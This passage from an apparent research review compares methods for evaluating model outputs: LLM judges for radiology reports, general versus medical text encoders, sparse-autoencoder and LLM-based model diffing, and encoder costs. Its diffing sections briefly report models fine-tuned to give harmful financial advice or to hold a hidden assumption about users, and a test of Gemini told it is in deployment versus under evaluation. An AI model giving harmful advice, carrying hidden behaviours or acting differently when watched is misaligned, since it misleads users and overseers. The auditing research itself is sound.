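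On all 200 ReXVal pairs, RadMatch reached a τ of 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. Corbière and colleagues compare this with 0.63 for GREEN, but that figure is for its normalised score. According to Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, adding up GREEN's errors had already given 0.79. RadMatch's advantage is clearer on the RadEval candidates, where it reached 0.52 for clinically significant errors, more than twice the best earlier result its developers cite.

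The RadMatch paper also introduces a benchmark of 300 CT reports. A language model inserted errors into the reports, and two of four radiologists then counted them independently. For clinically significant errors, RadMatch's τ was 0.45, compared with 0.40 between radiologists. This can happen because each radiologist judges significance slightly differently, and a measure that falls between their judgments may agree with each of them better than they agree with one another. For total errors, the radiologists agreed much more closely, with a τ of 0.69, and RadMatch reached 0.53.

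The best way to summarise the judge's errors depends on what the radiologists were asked to do. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) tested several judging methods with the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. In one dataset, RadEval, radiologists had counted the errors in the reports. In the other, RaTE-Eval, which covers nine kinds of imaging, they had given each report an overall score from 0 to 5. In VERT, the team's own method, the model gives an overall score directly.

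| Method | RadEval, error counts | RaTE-Eval, overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN, score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN, number of errors | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| RadFact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |

GREEN's two rows come from the same list of errors. Counting the errors works best when radiologists also counted errors, and converting them into a score works better when radiologists gave a score. FineRadScore and CRIMSON did well on ReXVal but poorly on both datasets, so a high correlation on ReXVal is a poor predictor of results on other reports.

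The choice of language model matters less, provided it is capable enough. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight different models as the judge, and six of them scored between 0.79 and 0.82 on ReXVal. They report that the only specialised medical model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, did far worse than the others on two benchmarks. It was also by far the smallest, so this does not show that medical training makes a model a worse judge. Asking one of the larger models for an error count in a single step worked about as well as the three-step procedure, but gave no record of which findings disagreed.

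Judges detect reversed findings well. Huang, Yang and colleagues use Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, to check whether one report supports, contradicts or does not address each finding in the other. In a separate test on altered sentences, a version of their method with extra questions caught 91.9% of false negations. Given one falsely negated sentence and one unaltered sentence, it would rate the negated one as more suspect 97.7% of the time.

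Rewording that preserves a report's meaning can still mislead a judge. When Huang, Banerjee and colleagues gave FineRadScore a report and a paraphrase of it, it made 0.75 corrections per report with GPT-4 and 3.5 with Claude 3 Opus. The models rated most of these corrections as needing no clinical action. Both models are now old, and a current one might do better, but a researcher can run the same check on any judge.

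### A test that general encoders won

The strongest evidence against specialised medical encoders comes from a search task in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search* (Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues, 2024). The team chose 100 diagnosis codes from ICD-10-CM, the classification US hospitals use for billing. Each code has a short description, such as "Heart failure". GPT-3.5 reworded each description ten times, giving 1,000 queries. The team then encoded each query, found the nearest official description by Euclidean distance and checked whether it had the right code.

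The study tested 19 free encoders small enough to run without a graphics processor. The table shows some of them, with the share of queries each matched to the exact code and to the right category (the code's first three characters). "Trained to compare" means the training included pairs of texts, as described for sentence encoders at the start.

| Encoder | Medical specialisation | Trained to compare | Exact code (%) | Category (%) |
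|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v2-base | no | yes | 84.0 | 92.8 |
| e5-small-v2 | no | yes | 82.6 | 92.1 |
| S-PubMedBERT | yes | yes | 78.1 | 91.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | no | yes | 74.6 | 92.5 |
| ClinicalBERT | yes | no | 64.4 | 82.6 |
| BERT base | no | no | 52.1 | 76.4 |
| BioBERT | yes | no | 50.5 | 78.8 |
| PubMedBERT | yes | no | 48.9 | 76.0 |
| Longformer | no | no | 48.6 | 73.2 |
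| Clinical-Longformer | yes | no | 46.9 | 77.1 |
| BigBird | no | no | 36.0 | 64.2 |
| Clinical-BigBird | yes | no | 38.2 | 69.3 |

The best general encoder beat ClinicalBERT, the best of those the team classed as clinical, by almost 20 percentage points. For 87 queries, the three best general encoders all chose the correct code and the three best clinical ones all chose a wrong one. The reverse happened only twice. In one case, the query was "Heart collapse", and all three general encoders chose a code for a lung condition.

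Excoffier and colleagues suggest that the clinical encoders were trained on too little text, with too little variety. Medical descriptions also contain many ordinary words, and an encoder has to handle those well to recognise a rewording. They also suggest that training on sentences helped their best encoders, all of which had received it.

### Field, age or training objective

The results best fit the last of these explanations. All six encoders trained to compare texts beat all 13 others, whether medical or general. PubMedBERT and S-PubMedBERT have the same architecture and original medical training, but S-PubMedBERT was trained further on a large general search dataset, which raised its accuracy from 48.9% to 78.1%. An old architecture therefore cannot explain PubMedBERT's low score.

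Medical specialisation made little difference to exact matches when the models were otherwise similar. BioBERT scored 1.6 points below BERT, Clinical-Longformer scored 1.7 below Longformer, and Clinical-BigBird scored 2.2 above BigBird. With only 100 different codes, gaps this small could easily be due to chance. All three medical models were better at finding the right category, by 2 to 5 points, so their training may have helped a little with recognising the subject.

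The main result also depends on whether S-PubMedBERT counts as general or medical. Excoffier and colleagues counted it as general because of its later training. If it counts as medical, the gap between the best general and the best medical encoder shrinks from 19.6 points to 5.9. They did not test an encoder trained to compare texts using only medical data, and they acknowledge that one would have been a useful addition.

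Xu and colleagues come closer to supplying one. They built their radiology encoder, RadEvalBERT, from ModernBERT, a newer general model, and used contrastive training on radiology reports to teach it to compare texts. They tested it by searching for reports with the same diagnosis as a query report. The table gives the percentage of relevant reports among the first five results. The reports in the right-hand column came from outside the training sources.

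| Encoder | Five chest conditions | Eight conditions, new source |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.6 | 28.1 |
| ModernBERT | 39.4 | 23.0 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 38.6 | 23.4 |
| RadEvalBERT | 60.3 | 38.6 |

BioClinical ModernBERT, which has additional medical training but no training to compare texts, did no better than ModernBERT. Similarly, in the finance results, FinBERT did worse than a general sentence encoder of the same size. RadEvalBERT did much better than both ModernBERT models, including on reports from the new source. ModernBERT's newer architecture did not help by itself, since the older BERT did better.

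A specialised encoder can therefore do well if its training teaches it to compare texts. But Xu and colleagues did not include a general sentence encoder such as e5 or jina, so we cannot separate the benefit of radiology text from that of contrastive training in their test. Excoffier and colleagues included such encoders but no fully medical one. Running jina and RadEvalBERT on both tasks would provide the missing comparison.

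One task rewards matching rewordings of a diagnosis, and the other rewards finding reports with the same diagnosis. Neither tests negation. Among the six encoders trained to compare texts, the share of correct categories ranged only from 91.0% to 92.8%, while the share of exact codes ranged from 74.6% to 84.0%. The encoders were almost equally good at recognising the subject and differed mainly in finer distinctions, which an encoder needs to make well to compare clinical answers.

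Training aimed directly at negation may help more than general exposure to medical text. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes further training of encoders on triplets written by a language model, and reports that the variety of the examples mattered more than their number. For radiology, a triplet could have "No pneumothorax" as its anchor, "No evidence of collapsed lung" as the match and "Small pneumothorax" as the hard negative.

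### Grading reports and telling models apart

Nearly all of this evidence is about how well a measure grades a report against a reference. Telling two models apart is a different task, and none of these studies measures how many reports an encoder needs to do it. The MedQA predictions described earlier did compare models, but they were based on multiple-choice answers rather than clinical prose.

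Two models can make the same number of errors and still be easy to distinguish. If one misses every pneumothorax and the other invents just as many pleural effusions, even CheXbert's labels could be enough to tell them apart. Two models might also report identical findings in different styles. A general or style encoder might separate them easily, although a radiologist would grade them the same.

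An experiment by Corbière and colleagues shows how much grading reports can differ from comparing outputs. They used RadMatch to grade ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models against a fixed report describing a normal scan. On chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, the best model had 2.08 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the fixed report. On CT, the models had significantly more errors than the fixed report in 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset. Someone comparing outputs could still easily recognise the fixed report, because its text is the same for every scan.

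Individual findings can reveal much more about a model than its total score. The CT model Merlin reported a previous hysterectomy (removal of the womb) in 84% of studies in one dataset, and in 86% of patients whose reference report described a prostate. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 49% of studies whose reference did not mention it, compared with 11% for NV-Reason-CT.

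A difference that large can be detected without an encoder. If the reports are independent, about 22 such reports from each model are enough for the difference between 49% and 11% to equal three standard errors. A researcher could count how often each model mentions atelectasis, but would first have to know to look for that finding.

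## Explaining a difference in words

A researcher who does not know what to count can still compute the distance between two models' responses. But the distance is a single number, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the models differ in tone, length or the advice they give. The vectors used to compute the distance contain more information, but people can't read it directly.

### Why single coordinates mean nothing

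The losses that train sentence encoders depend only on distances or cosines between vectors. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but leaves every distance and cosine, and therefore the loss, the same. For example, rotating the earlier vectors, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (0.14, 0.99), and their cosine similarity is still 0.8. If the first coordinate had measured formality before the rotation, it would now mix formality with whatever the second one measured, and the loss would not favour the coordinates that are easier to interpret.

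There are probably also more concepts than coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a neural network represents each concept as a direction. The network can fit more directions than it has dimensions because any one text involves only a few concepts. Each coordinate then contributes to many concepts.

The researcher can still go back to the texts and read the pairs of responses that contribute most to the distance between the models. These are easy to find if both models answered the same queries, because the squared distance is then a sum with one term per query. Extreme pairs can mislead, however, since a single refusal or an answer stuck in a loop may be much further from the other model's answer than the two models' answers typically are from each other, so it is worth reading some randomly chosen pairs as well.

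Researchers can also train a classifier to tell the models apart, then read the responses it misclassifies. If nearly all the errors are on arithmetic questions, the models probably differ in how they answer the other questions. The researchers still have to describe that difference in words and check the description on responses they did not use to write it.

### Turning activations into labelled features

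Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, built vectors with readable coordinates. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team fed every response to one *reader model*, Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model had written it. For each token, the reader produces an activation vector x, and the SAE computes

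a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of a at zero. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately using few nonzero entries. Each entry of a is one feature, and this SAE has 65,536 of them.

An SAE's coordinates are readable because it is required to keep few of them active. Rotating the vector (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) raises the number of active coordinates from one to two, so such a rotation makes an SAE's loss worse but leaves a sentence encoder's loss unchanged. Each SAE feature therefore tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

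To compare two models, the team proceeded as follows:

1. Label each feature by giving a language model ten phrases on which the feature is active and ten on which it is not, and asking what sets them apart. The company Goodfire, which supplied the SAE, had already labelled most of its features.
2. For each response, record each feature's highest activation over all the tokens.
3. Compute the share of each model's responses in which the feature is active at least once, and subtract one share from the other.
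4. Take up to 200 features with the largest differences, relabel them using the new responses, and have a language model condense them into at most ten statements.
5. Have another language model, the *judge*, check every response against every statement.

If a feature labelled "offers further help" is active in 60 of 100 responses by one model and 14 of 100 by another, the difference is 46 percentage points, and the label describes it in words. To find what distinguished one model from many others, the team took the share of its responses in which a feature was active and subtracted the highest share among the other models.

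Taking each feature's highest activation preserves features that are active on only a few tokens. A closing offer of help may be ten tokens out of 300, so it would contribute little to an average, just as changing one sentence barely moved the vector of a full radiology report. The team also tested whether ordinary sentence vectors contain the same information by training classifiers to predict from them which features were active. Some features were much harder to predict than others that were equally common. Very specific features and very generic ones, such as points of grammar, seemed hardest, so a general encoder may miss those kinds of differences.

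The labels also let a researcher choose what a distance measures. When Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems with general encoders, the groups reflected the problems' topics, such as money or time. When they kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "First" and "Then".

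An SAE can also work on the vectors of an ordinary sentence encoder. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025), for example, applies one to a search encoder. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, cites a study of which concepts in a text predict an outcome, such as how many readers a headline attracts. In that study, SAE features gave better explanations than the raw coordinates of the same vectors.

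### Differences between real models

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with two that use only language models. In both, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the responses to each prompt and lists differences. One method then summarises the lists, and the other clusters them. The table gives the largest difference that each method found and the judge confirmed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarised lists | Clustered lists |
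|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 against nine other models | 46.3 | 17.7 | 46.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B against nine others | 38.1 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine others | 50.9 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 15.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is in deployment | 18.2 | 16.4 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told it is under evaluation | 23.4 | 17.1 | 20.0 |

The SAE and the clustered lists both showed that Grok-4 ends responses by offering more help and that GPT-OSS-120B uses a lot of tables. They differed most on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SAE statement describes an opening that affirms the model's willingness to help, such as "Of course!", while the clustered lists produced a vaguer statement about engaging and appreciative opening remarks. Both statements probably describe the same habit, but many models open in an engaging way, so the vaguer one distinguishes Gemini less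 well.

The SAE also needed fewer tokens to generate its statements. The comparisons with nine other models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE, 25.3 million with summarised lists and 27.5 million with clustered lists. The savings were smaller with only two sets of responses, from LLaVA-Next and Vicuna, which took 0.7, 1.7 and 1.3 million tokens respectively. The SAE's advantage grows with the number of models because it processes each response once and reuses the features, while the other methods process the responses again for every comparison. The counts exclude the judge's work, and the price of a token varies by model.

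For simple comparisons, asking a language model directly may be enough. The team tested the SAE on film descriptions of a known genre and on responses rewritten in a known tone. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The SAE averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the team gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference, the scores were 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones.

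### Differences that a language model proposes

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used language models both to propose differences between two models' responses and to score them. GPT-4o read small batches of paired responses and proposed axes on which they differed, such as "formal" to "friendly". Two cheaper models then judged which response in each pair was higher on each axis, seeing the pair in both orders. The team dropped any axis on which the judges barely agreed or the models being compared barely differed. A logistic regression used the scores on the remaining axes as coordinates to predict which model wrote which response. GPT-4o then read the pairs that the regression got wrong and proposed new axes, which automates the reading of a classifier's errors.

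The team measured accuracy on pairs that they had not used to find the axes or train the regression. Guessing would give 50%.

| Texts | Models | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with users | Llama-3-70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80.3 |
| News summaries | Command X against TNLG v2 | 71.3 |
| Mathematics solutions | GPT-4o against Llama-405B | 97.1 |
| Image captions | GPT-4V against Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.1 |

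On the conversations, ten preset axes, such as humour and conciseness, reached 72.1%. The discovered axes reached 68.7% after one round and overtook the preset ones only after GPT-4o had examined the errors. The near-perfect score on mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because Llama-405B put its steps under headings such as "Step 1", which a simple text search could find.

These accuracies could also help measure how complete an explanation is. If a fine-tuned source classifier, like those of Sun and colleagues, reached 97% on the same pairs where the worded axes reached 80%, the words would omit much of what separates the models. Dunlap and colleagues did not train such a classifier on their pairs.

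*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter statistical test. One language model reads about 20 pairs of responses to related prompts and proposes a description of how the two models differ. Another reads that description and a single new response, without being told which model wrote the response, and scores which of the two described behaviours it fits better. The team kept a description only if the scores separated the two models significantly after correcting for the number of descriptions tested. Each description cost about $0.09 to generate and test.

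Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was first given one of 36 hidden personas through its prompt. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, although the test prompts were about other personas.

The method can also return nothing. When the team compared a Llama model with a version trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. On prompts that asked the models to complete factual passages, about 10 of 50 passed, because the altered model more often gave vague or wrong answers. In another experiment, the team edited a model's weights to change ten facts, including one about Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model often drifted into discussing Albania, Belarus or the USSR, but a standard test of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

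### A direct comparison

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran an SAE method and a language-model method on the same three pairs of models. They generated statements from 1,000 real user prompts and tested the statements on 500 others. They adapted both methods. For instance, they gave the SAE's reader model the prompt as well as the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

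They scored each statement on its *frequency* f, the share of response pairs to which it applies, and its *accuracy*, how often it then points to the right model. A verified difference in frequency, the kind of score Jiang and colleagues used, merges the two:

score = f × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A statement that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.1. A statement that applies to every pair but is right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, gets the same score, 1 × (2 × 0.55 − 1) = 0.1, even though the first statement may reveal a rare and serious fault.

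Neither method was clearly better when the two measures were considered separately. The methods differed mainly in wording. For a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the language-model method reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that form tables. Both descriptions were correct, since the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

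The second pair was Qwen-2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice. The language-model method's statement of this applied to only 17 of the 500 test pairs (3.4%), but it was right for all 17. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model.

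Neither method found the hidden change in the third pair, where fine-tuning had taught Gemma-2-9B to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues found that the responses to their prompts never stated this assumption. A description of outputs cannot reveal a difference that is absent from them, so the researchers would have needed different prompts or access to the model's activations.

### When a readable explanation is wrong

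A feature can have an accurate label and still not explain what separates two models. Response length can mislead the SAE method, because a longer response has more chances to activate any feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, at random, in both models' text. It would appear in about 7% of responses of 68 tokens and 39% of responses of 496 tokens. The method would report a difference of 32 percentage points in that feature, even though the models differ only in response length. A judge would not catch the mistake, because the longer responses do contain the feature more often.

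One way to control for length is to compare responses of similar length. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a more general method that selects features while holding other variables constant, and length could be one of those variables.

Labels can also be wrong. The usual check, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to have a language model predict from the label alone where a feature will be active. A feature whose label does well on such checks may still be active on only some of the text the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts like those that activate a feature, then tested whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of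 1 for interpretability, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so the failures came from the features, not the texts.

A known cause is *feature absorption*. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. If two models discuss mathematics equally often but one prefers algebra, the SAE would make the one that prefers algebra appear to discuss mathematics less. *DECODE* (2026) points out that checking features one at a time does not detect this problem, because each feature looks sensible on its own. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines a related problem, in which features that are active on a noun become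 inactive when an adjective comes before it. A count of responses that mention "pneumothorax" could therefore miss some that mention a "small pneumothorax".

A judge may not catch a bad label either. LLaVA-Next sometimes inserts words such as "nobody" where they make no sense. One SAE statement describes the model's responses as appealing to "common or collective knowledge", which is probably a charitable interpretation of this glitch. The judge still confirmed the statement more often for LLaVA-Next's responses than for Vicuna's, by 15.9 percentage points.

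An incomplete explanation can still separate two models well. In the persona experiment by Pope and colleagues, about a third of the descriptions did not identify the hidden persona, though most of these described related traits. With these descriptions, a response from the altered model got the higher score about 90% of the time, compared with 96% for descriptions that identified the persona. Pope and colleagues therefore treat a passing description as a useful indicator, not as a full account of the cause.

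Judges are also influenced by what they are told about a text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a Claude judge scored texts higher when they carried a rival's name, while a Gemini judge scored them lower. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judges almost always declined to choose between two identical summaries with different labels, so the labels affected their judgments when the texts differed. Kempf and colleagues and Pope and colleagues both hid the models' names from their judges. But the description is also a cue, because a judge given the word "friendlier" will look for friendliness. A useful control is to run the whole procedure on two batches of responses from the same model. Any description that passes is then a false alarm.

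That control does not reveal differences the proposing model has overlooked. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's axes with differences between ChatGPT and human writers that 200 annotators had helped identify. VibeCheck found most of these differences but missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts. The team attributes this to the proposer, GPT-4o, which has the same weakness.

### Whether domain-specific encoders are easier to interpret

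The coordinates of vectors from a domain-specific encoder such as Fin-E5 are no easier to interpret than those from a general-purpose one, because rotating either encoder's vectors leaves its training loss unchanged.

A specialised encoder could still be easier to interpret if fewer things could cause a large distance between two answers. If an encoder responded only to whether earnings rose or fell, a large distance would mean that the answers disagreed about the direction. Training on financial text does not produce such an encoder. Fin-E5's training, for example, included nothing designed to remove tone, length or layout from its vectors. Even style encoders retained a good deal of information about topic. CheXbert's 14 labels and RadGraph's extracted findings are easier to interpret because each has a name, not because the models were trained on radiology reports.

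Before relying on an encoder, a researcher can test which kinds of change it responds to by making several edited versions of each answer in a set and measuring how far each edit moves the encoder's vectors. Each version should differ from the original in only one way, such as a different figure, a reversed direction ("rose" changed to "fell"), a warmer tone or a new layout. If only the reversed direction moves the vectors far, a large distance between two answers probably means that they differ in direction. If every edit moves the vectors by a similar amount, the encoder's specialisation has not made its distances easier to explain.

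The field of the texts matters for an SAE mainly because the SAE may lack features the comparison needs. Jiang and colleagues made feature labels from chat conversations, and the labels fitted about equally well on biology abstracts, a broad collection of texts and GPT-5's responses. But when the team planted an association between Croatian text and emojis in a dataset, a smaller SAE with about 16,000 features could not find it, probably because it had no feature for Croatian. A general SAE could similarly lack a feature for the side of the chest on which a finding appears. Jiang and colleagues suggest domain-specific SAEs as future work but did not test one.

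*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes vectors in which each coordinate is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, with the questions arranged in a hierarchy from general to specific. In a field with well-defined findings, specialists could write the questions themselves. A radiologist could start with "Does the report mention a lung abnormality?" and continue to "Does it mention atelectasis?" The researcher could then list the questions that two reports answer differently. The list would miss any difference that the radiologist had not thought to ask about.

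## What encoding costs and whether results survive a change of encoder

Answering a list of questions about every response usually requires a language model, which costs far more to run than an encoder. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) measured the difference in cost by comparing 26 encoders with ten language models on 37 tasks. The language models received prompts but no training for the tasks.

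The best language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77.6 out of 100, and the best encoder, Octen-8B, averaged 77.2, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). But one pass through the benchmark cost $154 with Gemini and $0.11 with Octen, a ratio of 1,431. Octen's price assumes a rented graphics processor running at full capacity. With a commercial encoder at $0.10 per million tokens, the ratio would be 338. The cheapest language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost $3.16, about 29 times as much as Octen, and scored 68.5.

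Encoders were also faster. On the same type of GPU, two open language models processed between 5,400 and 5,900 tokens a second. The slowest encoder processed 14,700 and the fastest 4.3 million, so the encoders were 2.5 to 736 times as fast.

The averages are nearly tied, but results differ between tasks. The right-hand column of the table gives the best score by any encoder, so it combines results from four encoders.

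| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Pair classification | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.8 |

Only the differences in retrieval and classification were statistically significant, and the retrieval difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing five kinds of task. The set-up also partly explains both differences. In retrieval, Gemini could read the whole collection of 82 to 415 documents together with the query, which is impossible with a large collection. In classification, the encoders used a nearest-neighbour readout with the full labelled training set, while the language models were given only the names of the labels.

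None of the 37 tasks compares language models. Clustering and classification come closest, because both are often used to make such comparisons, and spending the extra $154 did not improve results on those tasks. A language model is more likely to be worth its price when it has to read two texts together, as when a judge looks for contradictions between two radiology reports.

Expensive or large encoders were not always good. Jina-v5-Nano, with 212 million parameters, scored 73.9 at about a tenth of Octen's cost. E5-Mistral, the base model of Fin-E5, has 7.1 billion parameters and scored 52.2. On one dataset its similarities correlated negatively with human ratings. It did respectably in Tang and Yang's comparison, so a fault in the set-up, such as a missing instruction, could plausibly explain the poor results here. Anyone using an encoder for the first time should check it on a few pairs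 of texts whose similarity is obvious.

### The bill for comparing two models

A comparison has up to three costs: generating the responses, encoding them and, if no existing encoder will do, building a specialised one.

In the earlier example, a general encoder needs 450 responses per model to detect a difference and a more sensitive one needs 18. If each response is 300 tokens long and costs $0.001, the 900 responses from two models cost $0.90. The price is invented, but it is about what 300 tokens of Gemini 3 Flash output would cost at the rate El Assadi and colleagues list. Encoding the 270,000 tokens in those responses costs less than one cent at Octen's rate, or about three cents with the commercial encoder. This is such a small part of the total that the price of encoding is rarely a reason to pick a weaker encoder.

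Using Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge would cost about $5.90 at list prices, more than six times the cost of generating the responses, if it read all 900 responses and wrote 500 tokens about each, including its reasoning.

The cost of a specialised encoder is harder to estimate because it has several parts:

- *Data.* The team needs texts from the field, which it may have to buy, clean or generate with a language model.
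- *Labels.* Someone has to decide which texts should lie close together. Where this takes a radiologist or an accountant, it may well be the largest item.
- *Training.* Adapting an existing encoder can be cheap. Fin-E5 needed only 100 training steps.
- *Validation.* The team has to show that the encoder separates models with a known difference, does not separate two batches from the same model, and still works on topics outside its training data.
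- *Upkeep.* New models and new topics can make an encoder less accurate, as happened to the fine-tuned classifier that Ko and colleagues tested on later model versions.

El Assadi and colleagues rented a GPU at $2.49 an hour, so $500 would buy about 200 hours on it. If a specialist charged $50 an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, the same $500 would buy ten hours of their time.

### When a specialised encoder pays for itself

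Suppose the specialised encoder costs $500, again an invented figure, and reduces the number of responses needed per model from 450 to 18. Each comparison of two models then needs 864 fewer responses, which saves about $0.86, so the team recovers its $500 after about 579 comparisons. That number depends heavily on the price of a response.

| Assumed price per response | Saving per pair of models | Comparisons needed to recover $500 |
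|---|---|---|
| $0.001 | $0.86 | 579 |
| $0.01 | $8.64 | 58 |
| $0.10 | $86.40 | 6 |
| $1.00 | $864 | 1 |

Short chat answers belong near the top of the table. Long reasoning raises the price because providers charge for reasoning tokens as output. In the benchmark, reasoning made up 28% to 81% of the bill for the language models that used it. An agent that works on a task for an hour could cost a dollar or more per response, and at that price the encoder would pay for itself immediately.

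The table assumes new responses for every comparison, so it overstates the saving when a team compares many models with each other. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but each model has to answer the queries only once. At $0.001 a response, the specialised encoder would save 432 responses for each of the 20 models, or $8.64 in total, rather than $0.86 for each of the 190 pairs. The team would have to test about 1,158 models to recover its $500.

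Upkeep can remove the saving. A team that makes 100 comparisons a year at the lowest price saves $86 a year. If keeping the encoder up to date costs $100 a year, the team never recovers its investment.

A modest improvement in sensitivity provides most of the saving. The example assumes that the specialised encoder separates the models five times as well as the general one. An encoder that separated them only twice as well would need about 113 responses per model and would achieve 78% of the saving. A better general encoder, which costs nothing to build, might separate them that well.

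A specialised encoder is easier to justify if the general encoder has a blind spot. In the earlier example of a near-tie, the general encoder needed 4.5 million responses per model, which would cost $9,000 for two models at $0.001 per response. A $500 encoder that detects the difference would save money from the first comparison. When responses are cheap, the fact that general encoders miss a difference altogether is a better reason to build a specialised one than the fact that they need a few hundred more responses.

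A domain-specific encoder costs less to use when one has already been published. El Assadi and colleagues point out that all the users of a public encoder share the cost of training it. A researcher who downloads a finance or radiology encoder only has to validate it, and can use the responses already collected for that.

### Why raw distances from two encoders are not comparable

Trying a second encoder on stored responses costs a few cents, so a researcher can easily check whether a result depends on the encoder. The numbers will almost certainly change, but most of that change is not meaningful.

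The reason is that the training loss given at the start for nomic-embed-text-v1 depends on how much closer a text is to its partner than to the other documents. Adding a constant to every cosine doesn't change the loss, so a cosine of 0.8 for the partner and 0.4 for every other document gives the same loss as 0.6 and 0.2. Training recipes also use different values of the constant τ, which affects how widely the similarities spread. Two encoders can therefore rank the same texts in the same order while one gives unrelated texts a similarity of 0.2 and the other 0.6.

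Changing the encoder can shift raw similarity scores substantially. Khan, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Keywords Generation Using LLMs in a High-Volume Data Virtualization Service*, had three language models write search keywords for 38 scientific datasets. They scored the keywords by similarity to experts' keywords, once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and once with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The raw scores were about 0.25 higher with the Qwen encoder.

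To find out what score chance alone would give, the team compared each dataset's generated keywords with the expert keywords for the other datasets. They then rescaled each score:

rescaled score = (score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

A rescaled score of 0 means the keywords scored no better than keywords for the wrong dataset, and 1 means a perfect match. The team rescaled the scores for each dataset separately and then averaged them. YAKE, in the table, is an older method that picks phrases from the dataset's description without a language model.

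| Source of keywords | Qwen, raw | MiniLM, raw | Qwen, rescaled | MiniLM, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.749 | 0.532 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.728 | 0.474 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.721 | 0.441 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| YAKE | 0.705 | 0.422 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Wrong dataset | 0.633 | 0.307 | 0 | 0 |

After rescaling, the encoders' scores differ by at most 0.03. Comparing Mistral's raw score under the Qwen encoder (0.721) with Gemma's under MiniLM (0.532) would have wrongly ranked Mistral above Gemma. The raw scores also make the keywords look better than they are, since 0.749 is not far above the 0.633 that keywords for the wrong dataset get.

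The choice of baseline matters too. When Khan and colleagues took the wrong datasets only from the same project, where datasets share much of their vocabulary, the chance scores rose to 0.700 and 0.425. YAKE scored about the same, so its keywords identified the project but barely distinguished the datasets within it.

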